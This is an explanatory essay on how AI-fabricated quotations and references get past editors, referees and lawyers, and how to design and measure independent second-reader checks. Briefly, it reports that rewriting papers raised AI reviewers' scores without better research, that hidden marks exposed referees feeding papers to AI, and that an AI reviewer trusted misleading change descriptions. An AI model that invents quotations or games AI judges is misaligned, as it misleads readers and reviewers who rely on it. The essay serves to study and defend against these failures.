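In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth. Five days later Ben Mullin, a *New York Times* reporter, asked for the source of a quotation that the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Within two days the newspaper reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotations that failed verification.

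Editors and proofreaders spent 15 months on the book, making more than 4,000 tracked changes over five rounds. They challenged citations and, early on, caught the obvious inventions, such as links that led nowhere. But they missed some invented quotations that read well, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said.

Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and believes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. Rosenbaum has a reputation to repair, so this explanation calls for some caution. If it is right, an editor could have checked a quotation against its source in an early round, correctly approved it, and never learned that the wording changed afterwards. The only safe time to compare quotations with their sources is after the last change. Mullin found the problem by asking where a quotation came from,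 which took no special expertise.

Newspapers have made the same mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists cases up to July 2026, including a quotation that the *New York Times* attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. It was an AI-written summary of his views, in words he had not used. An editor who followed Canadian politics might have found it especially convincing because it sounded like him. Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* reports that Norway's press complaints committee ruled against the news site Nettavisen for publishing an AI-invented quotation attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, a former head of an environmental group.

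Sometimes the author is invented too. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by a fake writer and became suspicious only when the writer sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way. The editors had found the writing good enough, but the invoice revealed the deception because it had to match something outside the text.

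Tobitt notes that editors catch some fake writers before publication, but those cases seldom make the news. Known incidents can therefore illustrate how checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. That would require searching a complete body of published work.

### Counting invented references

Several referees read each paper accepted by a scientific conference. Anyone can then search for invented references the referees missed, because the conference publishes every accepted paper and readers can look up whether a cited work exists. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. They used a tool their company sells, which looks for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and staff examined what it flagged. They published 100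 invented references from 53 papers, each read by at least three referees.

Other researchers have counted in different ways. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) included real papers with badly wrong author lists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) compared titles with databases for three language technology conferences, then checked the unmatched ones by hand. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did much the same for eight conferences on AI and computer security. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

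| Who counted | Conferences | What a paper had to contain | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | One confirmed invention | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | Two likely inventions | About 5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | One reference that a manual search could not confirm | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | One untraceable or wrongly titled reference | 1.6% |
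| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS 2026 | One reference with fabricated details | 2.3% |

The two NeurIPS figures, 1.1% and 5%, are far apart. The 1.1% is probably too low, because GPTZero's staff say they found hundreds of invented citations but published only 100 confirmed ones. The 5% includes wrong author lists and seems to rest on automated checks, so it may contain some false alarms.

AI did not cause every bad reference. Xu and colleagues found a bad reference in 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024, and the share was no higher in the first two years of ChatGPT. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and the researchers traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. A referee who checked the title with the same button would have thought it was correct. Still, bad references became much more common in 2025. At the language conferences that Sakai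 and colleagues studied, the share of affected papers rose from 0.3% to 2.6% in a year.

### Why the referees missed them

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by type. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27% mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a paper they never wrote. Another 4% had a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, so a referee who clicked it would see something that looked right. Ansari concludes that these references got through because they imitate the signs of genuine ones.

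That explains some of the fake references, but others were obviously fake. Two listed their first author as "Firstname Lastname", and another cited "John Smith and Jane Doe". No expert would believe those names, so the referees probably never read that part of the reference list. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of the 30 referees who answered said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of all respondents, 91.5% said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, and 3.2% said referees were.

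A referee can sensibly skip checking the references. At the rate Sakai and colleagues found for 2025, a referee would have to check about 39 papers to find one with an invented reference. At about 42 references per paper, that is more than 1,600 references, or about 27 hours of work at a minute each. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of an automated scan at about four cents a paper, so scanning the same 39 papers would cost less than two dollars.

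Automated checks catch most invented references but also raise many false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a tool that flagged 94 of GPTZero's 100 references, usually because the authors did not match. Its test set contained no genuine references, so it could not measure false alarms. Sakai and colleagues, who could measure them, flagged 2,950 papers, of which only one in ten had an invented reference. The suspicion was correct for 5% of papers with one suspicious reference and 77% of papers with four or more. A tool can therefore do the searching, but a person still has to confirm each result before accusing anyone.

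A scan can establish that a cited paper exists, which is the easier check, but a reader still has to open the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

### What the organisers did

NeurIPS had told its referees in 2025 to flag invented references, but the instruction alone was not enough. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the board's reply to the count. The board said that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author might have given an AI system a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the citation.

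A blog post with the sarcastic title *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) objects that this reply signals tolerance. AI researchers know that language models invent things, so those who leave no time for checking have evidently decided that accuracy is not a priority. The board is right that a false reference is weak evidence against an experiment, but it is good evidence that the author did not check some of the AI's output, and a referee has no equally easy way to find out what else went unchecked.

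Other conferences have acted more firmly. In late 2025, GPTZero scanned 300 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference, and confirmed 50 invented references. Some of the affected papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. According to ICLR (2026), the organisers then ran an automated check, which they say had a significant false positive rate. It flagged references such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the referees, looked at the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal.

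The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the papers for its 2026 conference after accepting them. It found more than 100 that cited non-existent work and rejected them, although some authors may already have booked travel. It later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Referees had caught many invented references at an earlier stage, and those papers were never accepted. ACL did not say how many there were, so nobody can calculate the referees' catch rate.

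### One firm's research in another firm's brief

Lawyers also rely on each other's drafts, and courts have begun to say who must check them. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in the federal court for the Central District of California, two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates, who used it in the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing it.

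*Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong in some way and at least two referred to cases that do not exist. After being alerted to the errors, the lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained several bogus citations. Correcting errors that someone else has pointed out takes much less work than checking all 27 citations.

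K&L Gates was nominally a second reader of the brief, since it received research it had not produced, but its lawyers acted as co-authors. They may have assumed that a fellow lawyer had read the cases, while the lawyer who wrote the outline may have expected the people who finished the brief to check it. The ABA Journal reports that Michael Wilner, the retired judge who decided the matter, struck out the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and punished no individual lawyer. The firms were jointly liable, so neither could avoid paying by blaming the other.

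In December 2025, a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over invented quotations and misstated cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). The judges held that the person who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI wrote them. The opposing lawyers had raised the problem. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find errors and no reason to trust the author, which is true of few second readers in offices or at journals. But they see a brief only after it has reached the court.

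### Referees who use AI

A conference that relies on referees to catch AI errors also has to consider whether the referees use AI themselves. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) describes an outside analysis that classed 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. A similar test labelled nearly all the 2022 reviews as human. The 21% is inexact because AI-detection software makes mistakes, and some of those reviews may have followed ICLR's rules, which allowed referees to use AI if they disclosed it.

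ICML, a third large conference, has firmer evidence of rule-breaking. It let some referees use AI in limited ways, while others agreed not to use it at all. The organisers hid marks in the papers that could reveal when a referee had given one to an AI system. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers caught 398 referees who had broken the rules. These referees were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them. Referees who used AI more carefully may well have escaped detection.

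An author and a referee who have never met may still share a source of error if both use AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI systems should not write reviews at present.

One problem with AI reviews is that they resemble each other too much. When researchers had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers, the scores from two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15. A second AI review therefore adds less than a second opinion should, unless the systems agree about something real that people overlook. The text of the AI reviews was also more alike than that of human reviews of the same paper. The gap was small in the real ICLR reviews, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated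 reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

Baumann and colleagues also found that authors can raise AI scores without improving the research. When language models rewrote the 60 papers with no new experiments or human supervision, AI reviewers scored them an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The rewriting models came from OpenAI's GPT family, and GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude reviewers did. This suggests that a model may favour text like its own, which would make it a poor check on an author who used the same model.

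Their comparison with the conference's decisions is less convincing. They measured how well average scores separated accepted papers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human scores reached 0.82 and AI scores 0.71. But the people who made those decisions could see the scores and may have given the human reviews more weight, so the result can't show which scores were closer to the papers' true quality.

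The case for AI reviews starts with the unreliability of human reviews. In an experiment at NeurIPS, different referees would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. AAAI, another AI conference, added AI reviews to the human ones in 2026, and survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own and to dwell on minor points.

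Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors point in different directions and partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews, while AI errors tend to point the same way. This is the covariance problem again. It is a strong argument against replacing all the referees with one model, but a much weaker one against adding one AI review to three human ones, where the AI's different weaknesses could help. Baumann and colleagues accept AI for tasks whose results are easy for people to verify, such as finding invented references.

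Better evidence may come soon from NeurIPS, which has randomly assigned referees in 2026 to work without AI, with free use of it, or with a structured form of help. Area chairs will judge the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

### AI feedback after the first draft

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a large randomised trial of AI feedback on peer reviews. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. An hour after a referee submitted a selected review, an AI system could post private comments on it. The system asked the referee to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer the referee's questions, and flagged rude remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms, and the referee could ignore its comments.

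| | With AI feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Referees who revised their review | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. The team chose those pairs from referees who had adopted most of the AI's suggestions, so the figure is a best case for the feedback.

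The trial did not measure whether referees caught more errors. The system rarely flagged a referee's misunderstanding of a paper, because its designers allowed this only when it could quote the passage that proved the mistake. But referees had to write down their opinion before the AI commented, which protected their independence. A conference could use the same order with an AI system that does look for errors.

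### Two people with the same narrow question

Peer review gives several people a broad task and lets each decide what to look at. By contrast, in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, two people separately read the same abstracts and record whether each study might be relevant. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial that Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020, found that pairs of screeners missed only 3%.

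If the two screeners' misses were fully independent, a pair would miss 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.7%, so the real pairs came fairly close. They had an advantage over the NeurIPS referees who overlooked "Firstname Lastname", because each screener had to give an answer on every abstract and could not assume that someone else was looking at it.

The next stage is data extraction, in which people copy results and other details from each study into a table. AI systems can now fill in the table for a person to check. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* cites a study in which AI-assisted extraction was 91.0% accurate across 9,341 items from 63 papers. People make mistakes without AI too, so the 9% error rate does not by itself count against the method. In the paper's own test, AI agreed well with manual extraction on structured facts but less well on items that needed interpretation.

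Other results are worse. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found that half of what the research tool Elicit extracted matched a person's version only partly or deviated from it, and they advise a human check. In health economics, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* gives these averages:

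| AI-assisted extraction | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Correct | 72.9% |
| Incorrect | 13.4% |
| Incomplete | 5.3% |
| Missing | 7.9% |

For costs, a quarter of the items were incorrect.

Some of these comparisons may understate the AI's accuracy. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, the standard is a table that two researchers extracted independently. If both made the same mistake, a tool that got the item right would appear wrong.

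A person who checks an AI-filled table will probably overlook missing items more often than wrong ones, as with the renewal clause that the contract memo left out. If the checker of the health economics data corrected nine in ten of the incorrect and incomplete items but only half of the missing ones, about 6% of the items in the finished table would still have errors, and two thirds of those would be omissions. A second person who extracts the data from the paper without seeing the table has to look for every item, including the ones the AI left out.

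## Designing and measuring a second-reader workflow

The colleague who checks the warehouse memo also needs to start from the source, so somebody has to control what the colleague receives and when. Suppose the company gives this job to a coordinator who did not work on the memo.

### The memo's route to the director

| Step | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | The coordinator picks memos that could do serious harm if they are wrong, plus a random sample of the rest | Mostly reasoning |
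| 2. Source | The colleague gets the whole contract, any amendments and the director's question | An experiment on reading order, and the Mayfield case |
| 3. First answer | The colleague records an answer, the clauses behind it and a confidence rating, and can't change this record later | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| 4. Memo | The colleague reads the memo and lists every difference, including anything that only one of them mentions | Mostly reasoning |
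| 5. AI's reasons | The colleague reads the AI-written justification last | Reasoning alone |
| 6. Log | The coordinator keeps the first answer, any later change and the reason for it | Standard research practice |
| 7. Decision | The company's lawyer settles any difference that would change the advice, and can stop the memo | Breast-screening studies and failures elsewhere |

The coordinator can judge the possible harm by how much money the company would commit and whether it could reverse the decision. If asked which memos need a check, the analyst would miss many AI-reinforced errors because the analyst believes those answers are right.

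A measured estimate of the AI's uncertainty could also guide the choice. Gommers describes a Dutch algorithm that estimates an AI system's uncertainty about each mammogram. In a test, the AI decided the cases with low estimated uncertainty and two radiologists read the rest. This cut the radiologists' workload by nearly 40% and left the recall and cancer detection rates about the same. The company would first have to test whether any confidence score it uses predicts real mistakes, and it could not use a chatbot's confident tone as a substitute for such a score.

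The coordinator should take the contract from the company's own files, so that the analyst doesn't choose which pages the colleague sees.

### Reading the contract before the memo

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after its sources. They showed 278 people four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. They rated the product after each stage.

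Whichever source participants read first anchored their opinion. The AI summaries had more influence when read before the reviews, while the reviews had about as much influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected their ratings more. A colleague who reads the memo first might likewise believe the contract settled the matter.

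This experiment can't show that reading the source first prevents mistakes, because it was about shopping, and a product rating has no right answer. But the reviews could displace an opinion that people had formed from the summary, which suggests that a colleague who has already seen the memo may still revise their opinion after reading the source.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Reading the contract before the memo helps less if the colleague doesn't form an opinion until they've read the memo. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of making experts record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's opinion along with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first.

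Radiologists who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing that the AI's was different, and they took no longer overall. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its diagnosis at the start did slightly better on average, though they lost most of the possible gain by following its mistakes.

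Answering before seeing the AI's answer may therefore bring little benefit to someone who works alone with a good AI system. It is more useful for a second reader, because the company already has the AI-assisted answer and needs an independent one to compare with it. The reader's reluctance to change their first answer helps here, as long as they don't have the final say.

The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The workflow should therefore send important differences to the lawyer automatically, because some will never reach the lawyer if the colleague has to decide which ones deserve arbitration.

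Other experiments have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and others in which people who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice, one by Green and Chen that found only a marginal gain in accuracy, and an earlier one of their own that found no anchoring. In Pesapane's study in Milan, radiologists who read first still abandoned many correct answers when the AI gave wrong advice. People who answer first can still be swayed by advice, but if nobody can edit the first answer, it stays on record even when the colleague later defers to the advice.

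The confidence rating helps show when that might happen. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 answers to their pattern puzzles where a person and the AI first disagreed. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. They did this analysis afterwards and on only 27 people, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that an unsure colleague will often withdraw a correct objection. A sensible but untested rule is that the colleague may withdraw an objection only by pointing to contract wording they had overlooked.

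### Hiding only part of the AI's output

A study at Radboud University in the Netherlands suggests that showing the colleague the memo's conclusion and holding back the reasons may not be enough. Gommers had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, at least 18 days apart. In one round they had no AI. In another they saw the AI's overall rating of the case immediately, but had to click a button to see which areas it had marked. In the third they saw both immediately. Gommers deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong.

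The results use the area under the curve, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

| Mammograms | No AI | Rating at once, marks on request | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (102) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| AI wrong (48) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All (150) | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

Delaying the marks made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, radiologists did worse with either form of help than with none. The scores are below 0.5 because these 48 cases were misleading for people too. All nine radiologists wanted to use AI and seven preferred to see the marks on request, so their preferences are a poor guide to what protects them from AI errors.

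In both AI rounds, the radiologists knew the AI's overall opinion from the start, so the study did not test a true answer-first design. Gommers recommends testing one. In the contract memo, the overall opinion is that the company can leave at any time. If the colleague could still see that opinion, hiding the explanation would probably protect them very little.

Danish breast screening comes closer to the full design. Radiologists in the Copenhagen region are told to consider the AI's marks only after evaluating the mammogram themselves. After the region introduced AI, cancer detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%. But the AI also determined how many radiologists read each case, so the results don't show how much the instruction contributed, or how faithfully the radiologists followed it. A form that shows the memo only after the colleague has submitted an answer would be more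 reliable than an instruction.

No experiment covered so far tests whether a second reader should see the memo before the AI's reasons. The argument for showing the memo first is that the second reader needs only the memo to notice a difference, and the AI's reasons might persuade them to overlook it.

### The log and the power to stop a memo

Researchers often measure the influence of advice by having people answer a question before and after receiving it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design for AI advice and calculates people's reliance on it from the difference between the two answers. A company that keeps both answers can do the same. The most useful figure is the share of correct first answers that colleagues abandon after seeing the memo.

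The company learns much less from a simple agreement rate. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. The auditors could have told which if the officers had recorded their own assessments before seeing the system's.

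The final step fails if the person who decides can't say no in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much help job seekers would get. According to the EDPS, advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. The company's lawyer needs the power to stop the memo even when the director wants to sign that afternoon. The lawyer also needs to know which of the two answers came from someone who had used AI, because screening panels have overruled many correct minority opinions.

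### What the reading costs

Suppose the company produces 1,000 AI-assisted memos a month, and 2% still contain a serious error when the analysts hand them over. A second reader spends ten minutes on each memo and catches 40% of the errors. Reading every memo takes 167 hours and catches eight of the 20 errors, which is about 21 hours per error caught.

Now suppose that the coordinator can identify a fifth of the memos that contain 80% of the errors:

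| What the reader covers | Errors present | Hours | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 memos | 20 | 167 | 8 | 21 |
| The riskiest 200 | 16 | 33 | 6.4 | 5 |
| The other 800 | 4 | 133 | 1.6 | 83 |

Reading the last 800 memos makes sense only if a missed error would hurt the company more than losing 83 hours of work. For some contracts it easily could, which is another reason to select memos by possible harm as well as by the chance of a mistake.

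False alarms add to the time required. If the reader wrongly flags 2% of sound memos and the lawyer spends half an hour on every flag, reading everything takes another 14 hours and reading the riskiest 200 takes another five. That brings the time spent per error caught to about 23 hours for reading everything and six hours for reading the riskiest 200.

Ten minutes is also too short for the workflow described here, because a colleague can't read a whole contract and work out an answer in that time. But the 167 hours needed for a quick look at every memo would also be enough for 50 minutes on each of the riskiest 200. The slower, blind check would catch more errors overall if it caught more than half of the 16 in that group. If it caught 70%, it would find about 11 instead of eight.

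Selecting the riskiest memos for second reading may also raise the share of errors that readers catch. Errors make up 8% of the riskiest 200 memos, compared with 2% of the full thousand, and readers tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Gommers proposes grouping high-risk mammograms for this reason but knows of no study that has tried it.

The length of a sitting may also matter. In a Norwegian study that Gommers describes, radiologists found 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth mammogram in a batch and 3.7 at the 150th. A large English trial with much smaller batches, typically of 35, found no benefit from having the second reader read the batch in reverse order. Two hundred memos a month is about ten each working day, so the reader doesn't need to read them in long batches.

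### Why some low-risk memos still need a reader

If nobody reads the other 800 memos, the four errors in them will go undetected. Worse, the company won't learn whether there are only four. The rule for choosing risky memos may be wrong from the start, or it may stop working when the analysts switch to a new AI system. A rule based on past errors also misses the kinds of errors that earlier readers overlooked. If no reader has ever noticed a missing renewal clause, the rule won't select memos because they might lack one.

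The coordinator should therefore mix a random sample of the low-risk memos in with the others, so that the reader can't tell which group a memo came from. The EDPS warns that organisations often review a sample only after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already be done. In this workflow, the reader can check the sampled memos before release.

A sample of 40 memos a month takes about seven hours to read and will rarely turn up an error. Over a year, the 480 sampled memos would contain two or three errors if the company's assumption is right, and the reader would probably find one. If the true error rate in this group were 5%, the reader would find about ten. A year's sample would therefore expose a failure of that size, but it can't confirm that the rate is as low as 0.5%. When a reader finds nothing in *n* items, a standard rule puts the upper limit for the rate at about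 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.6% here. Because the reader catches only 40% of errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. A slower, more careful reading of the sampled memos would be worthwhile, since the sample is mainly for measuring the error rate.

### Other uses for the same hours

A company with 167 hours to spend could use some of them to write a program instead of reading. The program could check that every clause number and quotation in a memo appears in the contract. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write and finds five of the 20 errors each month. That is eight hours of work per error found in the first month, but only 40 minutes per error over a year, plus upkeep. These figures are invented, but the general advantage is real because the program applies the same check to every memo.

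Such a program would pass the memo about the warehouse contract, since clause 14 exists and does mention 90 days' notice. Automated software tests are just as easy to repeat but, like the contract program, they catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. The company should still run these checks first, so that the second reader can spend their time on meaning and omissions.

An AI system can also act as a second reader, and the best recent test of this comes from software. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 code changes from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. AI agents then reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

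The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of the changes. On average, a review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes of computer time. Five months earlier, an Anthropic model had reached 47.7%. The Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the reviewers and the agent caught 82.1% of all the bugs.

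These results make a strong case for adding an AI reader. If human reviewers miss a bug, a fresh agent will find it nearly two times in three for the price of a cup of coffee. But the agent wrote about six comments per change, and someone has to read them. Suppose that 1,000 code changes contain 20 bugs, that the agent does as well as it did in the test, and that a developer needs two minutes to judge a comment:

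| What the developer reads | Developer's hours | Bugs the agent has named |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's top comment on each change | 33 | 8 |
| All the agent's comments | 209 | 15 |

Reading only the top comments would take 33 hours, the same as a person's quick look at the riskiest 200 memos. It might catch slightly more, but the AI would add about $3,000 to the cost. Reading all the comments would take longer than a person's quick look at every memo. The comparison favours the agent because it assumes the developer recognises every correct comment. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the results don't show how many comments the agent would write about code without bugs.

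The agents did much worse on 800 changes from one large company, scoring up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. The minimum term missing from the contract program is a bug of this kind.

Yang and colleagues also found cases where an agent trusted a misleading description of a code change, so an AI reader can be primed too. The company should give the AI reader the contract and the question before the memo, as it would a person, and should prefer a different model from the one the analyst used. A person still has to resolve the issues the AI reader raises. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching problems that would make the code hard to maintain, while the agents were relatively better at catching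 severe bugs, which is a good reason to use both.

### Planted errors

The figures in the cost example are useful only if the company knows its own catch rate. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors and count how many the reader finds. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. EDPS recommends this both to keep people alert and to measure their performance. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

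For the contract memos, the coordinator could take a sound memo, change one statement or remove one important clause, and send it to the colleague in the usual way. The coordinator would keep a list of the altered memos and withdraw each one before release. Staff should know that some memos contain planted errors, but not which ones.

A catch rate based on a few planted errors is very imprecise. If the colleague catches eight out of 20, the catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If the colleague catches 40 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%. Planting eight or nine errors a month would give the company a usable figure after a year. The company should count wrong statements and omissions separately, because a reader can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

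Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A memo that gives the notice period as 900 days tests only whether the colleague is paying attention. Past mistakes from the log work better, especially if the coordinator also kept the AI's reasons for them. Even these will be too easy to spot on average, because the log contains only errors that someone caught.

Planting errors makes them more common, which may make the colleague more careful. That is welcome, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continues. A company that plants errors for three months and then stops can't assume the rate will hold.

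### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors test how well a reader catches mistakes, and a blind re-reading of real memos can estimate how many errors remain. The coordinator gives the contracts and questions from a batch that one reader has checked to another reader, who records their own answers before seeing the memos or the first reader's findings. The lawyer then confirms which reported errors are real, since false alarms would distort the count.

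Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. For two readers, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of errors each one found and *m* the number that both found. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reader caught half of the errors the first reader found. If the second reader also caught half of all the errors, then 15 is half of the total, so *N* is 30. Together, the two readers found 25 different errors, so both missed the other five.

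With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate by four in either direction. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the second reader is equally likely to catch errors the first reader found and errors the first reader missed. Usually the same errors are easy for both readers. The 20 errors the first reader found then include too many easy ones, and the second reader's success with them exaggerates how well that reader finds the rest.

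Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two readers' chances of catching a given error. On average, the formula gives roughly

true total × E[*c*₁] × E[*c*₂] ÷ (E[*c*₁] × E[*c*₂] + Cov(*c*₁, *c*₂))

When this covariance is positive, two readers miss more errors together than their separate scores predict, and the estimate is too low.

The mistake can be very large. Imagine that the batch really contains 60 errors, 12 of them easy and 48 hard:

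| | Easy errors (12) | Hard errors (48) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader finds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Second reader finds | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Both find | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Neither finds | 0 | 35 | 35 |

Within each group the two readers work independently, and the totals are the same as in the first example. The formula again gives five remaining errors, but the true number is 35.

In the code reviews, human reviewers caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs that Yang and colleagues collected, the best agent caught 719, and both caught the same 398. From these counts, capture-recapture estimates a total of 903 bugs, which would leave 82 uncaught. The actual number uncaught was 179, more than twice as many, and the 1,000 includes only bugs that somebody eventually found.

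The company should therefore treat the result as a minimum. Readers with different methods, such as a lawyer and an AI system that works from the contract, will probably give a better estimate than two similar colleagues. The formula is useless if the second reader has seen the first reader's findings, because the overlap then measures agreement rather than how many errors each would find alone.

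### A legal requirement for two people

Most companies can choose whether to have a second reader, but the EU's AI Act will require two people for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

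The rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to deportation or to arrest, as it did in the Mayfield case.

The second person also doesn't have to be independent in the stricter senses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage that accompanies the law, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Neither the article nor the recital requires that the second person not know what the first decided. A regulator might read "separately" more strictly, but an organisation could plausibly comply with a check in which the second person already knows the first's decision.

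Letting the second person see the first one's decision could remove much of the protection. If each person, working blind, would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second person instead sees the first one's confirmations and goes along with 60% of the wrong ones, 6% will get through. The two-person rule also covers only the matches that the system reports, so nobody has to look for people it failed to recognise.

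The two-person rule now applies from 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*), so organisations have time to design something better than the minimum. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*) and took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

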